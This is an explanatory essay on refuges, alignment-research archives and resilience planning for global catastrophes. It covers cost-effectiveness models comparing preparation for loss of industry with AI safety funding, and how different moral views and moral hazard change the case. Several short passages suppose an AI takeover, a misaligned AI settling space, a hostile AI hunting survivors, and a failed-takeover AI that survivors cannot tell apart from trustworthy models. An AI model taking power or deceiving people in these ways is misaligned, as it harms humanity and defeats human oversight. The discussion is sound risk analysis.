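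In a forum discussion, Peter Salib distinguishes between keeping alignment knowledge and rediscovering it. A society that rediscovered how to build powerful AI might rediscover how to align it at about the same time, because several current ways of making AI safer closely resemble the ways of making it capable. Reinforcement learning, for example, in which developers reward a system for the behavior they want, serves both purposes. Salib acknowledges that nobody knows whether today's methods will work on a superintelligence. If the methods that do work have little to do with making AI capable, rediscovery would be much less reliable.

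The value of a rebuilt civilization depends on how much people would know about controlling AI by the time they could build it. An archive that preserved instructions for building powerful AI but not the safety research could leave survivors worse off than no archive. But safety researchers need capable systems to experiment on, so leaving out everything about how to build AI would make the safety research harder to use.

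Survivors could also learn what people knew about alignment from the AI models that remained, if they could tell which models to trust. After a failed takeover, those models might include the AI that attempted it, and the survivors would have lost many of the experts who could identify it.

### Plans to carry alignment research through a catastrophe

One proposal combines an archive with a set of havens. Volunteers would gather existing alignment research and put it into kits. Small grants would pay people around the world to hide the kits in places likely to stay undisturbed for a long time. A basic kit would contain only work done before the collapse, while an advanced one would let survivors add to that work.

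The havens would let researchers continue their work after a disaster. Each would have supplies for the initial crisis and enough farmland or fishing to feed people who spent much of their time on research. The organizers would draw up a list of researchers, tell them how to reach the haven, and encourage them to move there temporarily when the danger seemed high. Other residents would grow the food.

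Archives like these can use paper, microfilm or engraved metal, which people can read with simple tools. Stainless steel is strong but still corrodes slowly. Losing a millimeter hardly matters to a thick beam, but it would wipe out shallow lettering. Etched glass doesn't rust, but it can break.

The archive is much the easier part to justify because it is cheap and people could store copies with ordinary manuals on farming and medicine. It can't preserve a solution that nobody has found, so its main use may be to save later researchers from repeating old mistakes. A plain account of what happened, written for readers who have never seen a computer, might influence a future government more than a large collection of technical papers would.

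Havens face most of the problems of other refuges, and they also have to attract residents with rare skills. The public might see them as an escape plan for an elite. Unlike most refuges, they aim to raise *v* as well as *p*. If a small research group survived for two generations but trained no successors, the gain in *v* would disappear.

### What would exist if humans died out?

The formula compares a rebuilt civilization with extinction, which the examples have valued at zero. But something else might take humanity's place, and a refuge would then add only the difference in value between the rebuilt civilization and that replacement.

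Another species might build a civilization. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that insects and bony fish appeared about 400 million years ago, and that the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years. Evolution could have time to produce intelligent creatures again, especially if apes or whales survived. Whales have large brains, but it is hard to imagine them keeping written records underwater. The center guesses there is about a 10% chance that another species would eventually settle space.

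The center suggests that a successor civilization descended from bonobos might be more compassionate than ours, and one descended from chimpanzees less so. Suppose extinction would leave a 10% chance of a successor, whose future would on average be as good as a rebuilt human one, at 0.6. Extinction is then worth 0.06, *v* falls from 0.6 to 0.54, and the refuge in the first example is worth 0.00027 instead of 0.0003. This assumes that survivors who never rebuilt would leave another species the same chance.

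If AI killed everyone, the AI itself might succeed humanity. MacAskill writes that it might fill space with something worthless, create terrible suffering, or build a strange civilization that flourished on its own terms. He also mentions a pandemic that kills everyone but leaves AI systems able to continue civilization. Giving AI systems good values beforehand could make such futures better, although he concedes that developers who failed badly enough to allow a takeover would probably have failed to instill good values too.

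An AI that destroyed the biosphere would also remove the chance of another species evolving. And if the AI had already begun to settle space, a few hundred people in a mine could do little to change what it did there. In an AI takeover, their survival may therefore make little difference on a cosmic scale, even though it would matter enormously to them.

### How moral views change the verdict

People who agree that it matters whether future generations exist can still disagree about how much it matters. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead asks whether each additional period of human flourishing adds as much value as the one before. Someone who thinks the total value levels off has less reason to sacrifice present lives for a slightly higher chance of a billion-year future.

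#### Counting all future happiness

Total utilitarians add up all happiness and subtract all suffering, whenever it occurs. According to *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that this view implies we should maximize the chance that humanity eventually settles space. The number of future lives can then justify even a refuge that will probably never be needed, but only if *v* is positive.

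The same view is also a reason to care about disasters that would leave survivors. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a 2008 survey in which the median estimate was a 10% chance that nuclear war would kill more than a billion people and a 1% chance that it would cause extinction. If a war that killed more than a billion people but left survivors had a one in ten chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects, such wars would add 0.9 percentage points of long-run risk, nearly as much as the 1 point from extinction. Beckstead applies this reasoning to most global catastrophes but treats AI as a possible exception because it may be more likely to kill everyone.

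A total utilitarian who accepts that argument has reason to consider recovery measures and the prevention of milder disasters as well as refuges. A measure that also improved the rebuilt society's values would be even better.

#### Counting only people alive now

Someone who cares only about people already alive can drop *r* and *v* from the calculation and ask how many of them a measure would save, for how long and at what cost. A refuge for 150 people looks poor by this standard, as Beckstead recognized, while emergency food for millions could look excellent even if it did nothing for the distant future.

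*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* uses standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that the US government should spend more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. It concludes that such a policy would be much better than the status quo for the present generation and for the long-term future. This argument for prevention does not extend easily to a bunker whose main purpose is to let unborn generations exist.

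On this view, what people's distant descendants might do or suffer doesn't count, so saving people who are alive now would rarely be bad. It would be bad only if the disaster were so terrible that the survivors would rather have died.

#### Giving priority to preventing suffering

A good future could still contain a lot of suffering. Suppose the good future in the first example contains 1.1 units of happiness and 0.1 units of suffering, for a total of 1, and the lost future contains neither. Anyone who weights suffering more than 11 times as heavily as happiness will judge even the good future worse than extinction, and *v* will be negative.

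Pure negative utilitarians count only suffering. If extinction would leave an empty world, they can't regard any future with suffering as an improvement. But if wild animals survived, people might one day reduce their suffering, or might spread them to other planets. The sign of *v* would depend on which they did.

In 2013, the Center on Long-Term Risk thought that even pure negative utilitarians might want to prevent catastrophes, because war and disorder could lead to a reckless AI race, with less compromise and more suffering in the distant future. It did not extend this argument to shelters or recovery measures. These measures come too late to prevent the disorder, but they help people survive, and the survivors' descendants might then cause suffering on a cosmic scale. The center also worried that such measures might make people less careful to avoid disasters.

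A note from 2015 is more pessimistic and withdraws support for reducing extinction risks other than those from advanced AI. Some of these other risks, such as malicious use of biotechnology, have a real chance of killing everyone, which would prevent humanity from spreading suffering through space. The note treats AI differently because most misaligned AIs would settle space and could cause as much suffering there as people would. If an AI takes over anyway, a refuge has little effect on total suffering.

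The center says that people should never support a catastrophe, even if their calculations seem to favor one, because so many others care deeply about preventing the immediate harm. It recommends promoting cooperation between countries and between rival AI projects. It also allows a possible exception for recovery measures that substantially help keep society stable after a disaster that most people survive. Backup food and power for a whole country might qualify, but a sealed bunker for 150 people would not.

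## Models comparing the cost-effectiveness of resilience and AI safety

Donors who think recovery measures are worthwhile might still do more good by funding AI safety, the research meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) used two mathematical models to compare these options in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*. They found that the first money spent on preparing for a loss of industry would almost certainly do more good than extra money for AI safety. The last dollar of a roughly $40 million budget for such preparation had a 50% to 88% chance of doing more good.

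Denkenberger belongs to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that does this kind of preparation. The paper acknowledges its authors' ties to the field but points out that two of the four have also published on AI safety.

### Disasters that stop industry

The paper covers disasters that disable electricity and industry without blocking sunlight. A solar storm could destroy the large transformers that power grids depend on, and replacing them can take months or years. Nuclear explosions high above the Earth could burn out electronics across whole continents. A severe pandemic could keep so many people at home that power stations shut down.

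Hackers could also attack many grids at once. Denkenberger and colleagues' EA Forum summary of a draft lists a computer virus driven by narrow AI, meaning AI that can do only one kind of task. The published paper lists coordinated cyberattacks instead, and also mentions that people might cut off the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI.

Protecting grids against solar storms and nuclear electromagnetic pulses would cost about $20 billion in the United States and perhaps $100 billion worldwide. A proposed backup plan for feeding people and keeping them in contact if the grids fail would be much cheaper. About $5 million would buy ten shortwave radio stations that can reach across oceans and 4,000 receivers that can print messages. Around 80% of the world's people could reach a receiver within a day without a motor vehicle. The rest of the budget would go toward government plans and tested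 instructions for tasks such as making water safe, building hand tools and converting a car so that animals can pull it.

### The two models and their inputs

A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges of plausible values for each run, to show how often each result occurs. This one used 32,000 draws. Its two versions have nearly the same structure but different inputs.

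Model 1 uses Denkenberger's estimates and a poll from a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. After a presentation, the audience estimated how much of humanity's long-run potential a global loss of industry would destroy, with and without about $30 million of preparation. Model 2 uses the estimates of Anders Sandberg, then at the Future of Humanity Institute.

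The averages below are for a near-total loss of industry worldwide. Both models also include disasters that disable about a tenth of the world's industry.

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster each year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 25 | 20 |
| Share of the long-run future lost | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the preparation prevents | 40% | 3% |
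| Cost of the preparation | $30 million | $50 million |

Multiplying the first four rows gives a rough estimate of the benefit. The preparation saves about 0.5% of the value of the long-run future in Model 1 and about 0.004% in Model 2.

The authors compared these benefits with those of AI safety research beyond the $3 billion they expected the field to receive in total. They adapted the AI part of the model from work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey.

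### What the models found

The models assume logarithmic returns, so each doubling of spending does about the same amount of good. The first dollars therefore do far more good than the last. Past direct spending on this kind of preparation was estimated at less than $100,000.

The ratios in this table divide the average benefit per dollar of preparation by the average benefit per dollar of AI safety work.

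| Dollar spent on preparation | Model 1: chance it does more good | Model 1: ratio | Model 2: chance it does more good | Model 2: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar, as of 2021 | Over 99% | 5,000 | 99% | 20 |
| The average dollar | 95% | 100 | 76% | 0.2 |
| The last dollar | 88% | 20 | 50% | 0.05 |

The range of 50% to 88% is for the last dollar. ALLFED's own summary of the paper applies it to the average dollar, but the range for the average dollar is 76% to 95%.

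In Model 2, the average dollar of preparation has a 76% chance of doing more good than AI safety spending, but does a fifth as much good on average. Both can be true because the estimates for AI safety vary more widely and include a small chance of a very large benefit. Suppose one project always saves ten lives, while another usually saves one life but has a 10% chance of saving a thousand. The first project does better nine times out of ten, but the second saves about ten times as many lives on average.

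The authors think the probabilities are more reliable than the ratios, which depend heavily on rare, extreme draws. But a donor who wants to do the most good on average should care about the ratios. Under logarithmic returns, the ratio in Model 2 starts at 20 and falls to 1 once total spending reaches about $2 million, after which further money would do more good in AI safety. In Model 1, the ratio reaches 1 at about $500 million. Under both models, a small first investment therefore does more good in resilience than in AI safety, but this holds for most of the $40 million only under Model 1.

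The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *New Paper on Artificial Intelligence, Solar Storms and Pandemics* explains that AI safety still deserves more money in total, but preparing for electricity loss does more good per dollar because so few people have worked on it.

### How sturdy the result is

The paper tested the result by setting inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until AI safety came out ahead, which took seven inputs in Model 1 and four in Model 2. It concluded that the case for spending a significant amount on preparation was "quite robust."

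The tests were narrower than that phrase suggests, because they covered only the next dollar, where the case for preparation is strongest. For the average dollar in Model 2, AI safety has the higher benefit even with the original inputs. The tests also varied only the inputs for preparation and kept those for AI safety fixed.

The models also cannot account for mistakes in their own structure. One reader of the EA Forum draft called a claim of "99%-100% confidence" crazy. The authors agreed to present the figure as a result of the model, and they say doubts about the model itself would probably lower it.

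### Which inputs matter most

Based on the averages in the first table, preparation does about 200 times as much good per dollar in Model 1 as in Model 2. The largest part of that gap comes from the share of the loss that preparation would prevent, which is 40% in Model 1 and 3% in Model 2. Nobody has tested the radios and instructions in a real collapse, so neither number comes from observation.

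Whether the project is worth funding depends most on the long-run loss. In the formula for a survival measure's long-run value, this loss combines the chance that survivors never rebuild with the chance that they build something worse. If a collapse did no lasting damage, preparation would have no long-run benefit in either model, although it could still save billions of people alive today.

The evidence for this number is thin. The conference poll offered four ranges, and half of the respondents chose the highest, 10% to 100%. The paper recorded all of these answers as 30%, so someone who expected a 10% loss counted the same as someone who expected 90%.

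The estimates for smaller disasters depend on even less evidence. For the long-run damage from losing a tenth of industry, Model 1 uses an average of 13% from a survey about losing a tenth of the world's food. A companion paper, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022), reports that the survey went to 32 researchers and eight replied. Two of the eight had co-written the paper. Model 1's results are more sensitive to this input than to any other.

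The published paper is also inconsistent about Sandberg's estimate for the same input. The text gives an average of 0.4%, but the range in the table of inputs implies about 0.03%. The smaller number fits the paper's results better.

Rodriguez's more optimistic estimates put the chance of recovery above 99%, which suggests a much smaller loss than the poll does. If the long-run loss were 1% instead of 7%, the ratio for the next dollar in Model 2 would fall from 20 to about 3, and the ratio for the average dollar would fall to about 0.03. But her figures leave out wars and worse values, so the true loss could be larger.

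### How the inputs have aged

These inputs predate current AI. The poll dates from 2018, and the 2021 paper describes the AI of its time as narrow, using the example of playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!* The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how to allocate money in 2026 unless someone updates it.

The companion paper slightly revises the AI inputs, which together imply that AI would destroy about 5% of the long-run future on average. It also assumes that about 500 people will be working on AI safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, that doubling their work would prevent another 3% of the bad outcomes, and that each researcher's career costs $6 million.

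Later estimates of the risk vary widely. MIRI's figure of more than 90% is over 18 times the 5%. Grilo (2024), in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, guesses that AI has a 0.001% chance of causing extinction in a given year before 2050. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record on short-term questions, gave 1%.

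A higher risk makes AI safety work more valuable only if the work can reduce that risk. The model's range for the effect of doubling that work is 0.1% to 10%, and alignment research published since then has not produced an agreed number.

AI safety funding has changed too. The models assume a total of $3 billion, but Grilo estimates that AI safety research received about $114 million in 2023, and at that rate $3 billion would take 26 years to spend. If the field has received less than that by the time its work matters, its next dollar is worth more than the models assume. With a total of $1 billion, for example, it would be worth three times as much.

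The $100,000 figure for preparation may also be out of date. One fund had given ALLFED $2.88 million by 2023, though much of ALLFED's work is on food for disasters that block the sun. If $1 million of relevant work now exists, the next dollar is worth a tenth of what it was in 2021.

Advanced AI would also shorten the period in which preparation is useful because, as the companion paper explains, it might destroy humanity or provide much better ways to cope with a disaster. If it arrives in five years, preparation loses at least three-quarters of its value in both models. Five years is also the pessimistic value in Model 2's sensitivity test, so anyone who expects advanced AI that soon already accepts one of the four changes needed to reverse the result.

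Growiec and Prettner (2025) used an economic model to argue that even a small chance of an AI catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety. A similar argument applies to other catastrophes.

### Whether a long delay would matter

A reader of the 2021 paper's draft offered a simpler case for preparation, but it assumes a higher chance of saving the world than either model implies. The reader argued that if people are willing to spend $3 billion on AI safety, they must value the world at $3 billion or more, so a 1% chance of saving it is worth at least $30 million. Model 1's averages imply a chance of about 0.5%, and Model 2's imply less than 0.005%.

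The same reader objected that losing industry might improve the long-run future. They argued that another thousand years of history would matter little compared with the billions of years humanity could have, and that a shortage of supercomputers would slow the development of powerful AI more than it slowed safety research. They suggested hiding a supercomputer in a time capsule, but also warned against giving anyone a reason to cause a collapse on purpose.

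The authors replied that the model could include such a benefit. They added that survivors without industry would be more exposed to supervolcanoes and asteroids, and that a society that had lost its cities would do no AI safety work. Even a society that had lost only its industry could support far fewer researchers, who would "just be doing math on paper."

The point about research is stronger than the one about natural disasters. With Rodriguez's longer estimate of 870,000 years before natural extinction, the chance of extinction in any given thousand years is about 0.1%. That is too low to explain most of a 7% or 16% loss, which requires a serious chance that civilization never recovers or recovers with worse values.

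The objection is correct that delay alone does little harm on this scale. But it depends on people eventually recovering and using the extra time well, and it leaves out the billions who might starve first.

### Estimates for bunkers

The 2021 models cover plans and equipment for the whole population. Estimates for bunkers are rougher and differ mainly because people disagree about how likely extinction is.

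Grilo calculated the value of shelters against asteroids and comets. He used Jean-Marc Salotti's estimate that impacts have about a 2-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction over a century, and assumed that shelters costing $182 billion would halve that risk. In a later forum discussion, he calculated that the shelters would cost $207 trillion per life saved, about twice the size of the world economy.

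Even that figure is too favorable to the shelters in one respect, because the calculation counts all eight billion people as saved, although anyone outside would still die. But as Grilo acknowledged, it leaves out less extreme disasters in which shelters could be useful.

Someone working on shelter designs estimated in reply that one bunker would cost $200 million to $20 billion, including about twenty years of operation. The range is wide because the bunker might need its own nuclear reactor or could use a nearby hydroelectric plant. Guarding the air intakes against attackers could be extremely expensive, and the residents would have to replace filters from the inside.

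Grilo used a central cost estimate of $398 million and assumed that the bunker would halve the chance of a pathogen causing extinction between 2031 and 2050. Based on the superforecasters' estimates, that chance is about 0.0027%, so the bunker would reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.0013 percentage points. He thought this was enough to meet one large funder's conservative standard. If the bunker cost $20 billion, it would be about fifty times less cost-effective.

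The designer also argued that a donor can control whether a bunker gets built, while AI safety depends on what companies and governments do. But even if the bunker is built successfully, the disaster it protects against may never happen.

#### Do forecasters overrate extinction?

Grilo doubted his own favorable result because he thinks forecasters greatly overestimate the chance of extinction. He estimates that nuclear war has about a 1-in-170-billion chance of causing extinction in a given year, while the superforecasters' figure is about 600,000 times higher. He reasons that if they are that wrong about nuclear war, they are probably too pessimistic about pandemics as well.

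His estimate combines two numbers. The first comes from the death tolls of past wars. For the second, he multiplied three probabilities:

- a 1.3% chance each year that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war;
- a 4.2% chance that the world then produces too little food;
- a one-in-a-million chance that this causes extinction.

The argument depends heavily on the last number. Grilo based it on how long a typical mammal species lasts, about a million years. One reader objected that this gives the risk in an average year, not during a worldwide famine. Grilo's reasoning would also imply that a nuclear war adds nothing to the danger.

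Another reader argued that an estimate has to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. If there is a 10% chance that the true risk is 0.001%, the overall estimate must be at least 0.0001%. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some models implied that the defaults that followed were practically impossible. Grilo replied that his model would have to miss 99.9998% of the risk for the superforecasters to be right.

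His critics have the stronger argument. Forecasters may well be much too pessimistic, but an estimate as low as one in 170 billion needs stronger support than the lifespan of an average mammal species. The forecasts are also imprecise. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (2024), Grilo found that 10 of 161 forecasters put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at exactly zero, and 7 of 163 did the same for AI.

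A bunker's estimated value is proportional to these numbers. If the risk from pathogens is a thousand times lower than the superforecasters think, the bunker is a thousand times less cost-effective. None of these estimates accounts for the possibility that a hostile AI would search for the people inside.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard arises when protection from a loss makes people less careful to avoid it. Critics of refuges worry that wealthy and powerful people with access to one would do less to prevent engineered pandemics or misaligned AI. These critics would rather fund measures that protect everyone.

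The 2021 models set the average effect of moral hazard at zero. Denkenberger and colleagues reasoned that the effect could be harmful or beneficial. Governments with a backup plan might spend less on protecting their power grids, but terrorists who wanted to destroy civilization might give up if they knew it could survive the attack. Model 1 allows the effect to reduce or increase the benefits by about 3%, and Model 2 leaves it out.

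The companion paper on resilient foods bases its estimate of moral hazard on history. Research on nuclear winter raised the expected deaths from a nuclear war about tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions. Nuclear arsenals then shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended, which might have reduced the potential damage by 10%. Denkenberger and colleagues inferred that people respond only weakly to changes in how bad a war would be, so a backup food supply would lose about 1% of its benefit to moral hazard. The average losses in their two models are 4% and 0.4%.

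This is one historical case with several possible explanations, including the Soviet Union's financial troubles. It also concerns food for whole populations. Neither paper considers what happens when the people who control a danger are safer from it than everyone else.

The less a measure helps, the less moral hazard it takes to cancel the benefit. If preparation prevents 40% of the harm from a disaster, as in Model 1, the disaster would have to become about 67% more likely before the preparation did more harm than good. If it prevents 3%, as in Model 2, an increase of about 3% is enough.

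An even smaller increase in risk would cancel out the benefit of a small refuge. Suppose the refuge would prevent extinction in one of every hundred disasters that would otherwise kill everyone. If it made its owners careless enough to raise the chance of such a disaster by 1%, it would no longer reduce the risk of extinction, and everyone outside would be in more danger. An AI executive with a private bunker could have this effect unintentionally, though neither paper offers evidence on whether bunkers change their owners' behavior.

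Preparing the whole population could have the opposite effect if it makes leaders more willing to shut down a dangerous AI, as Gruetzemacher expects. The 2021 models do not include this possible benefit.
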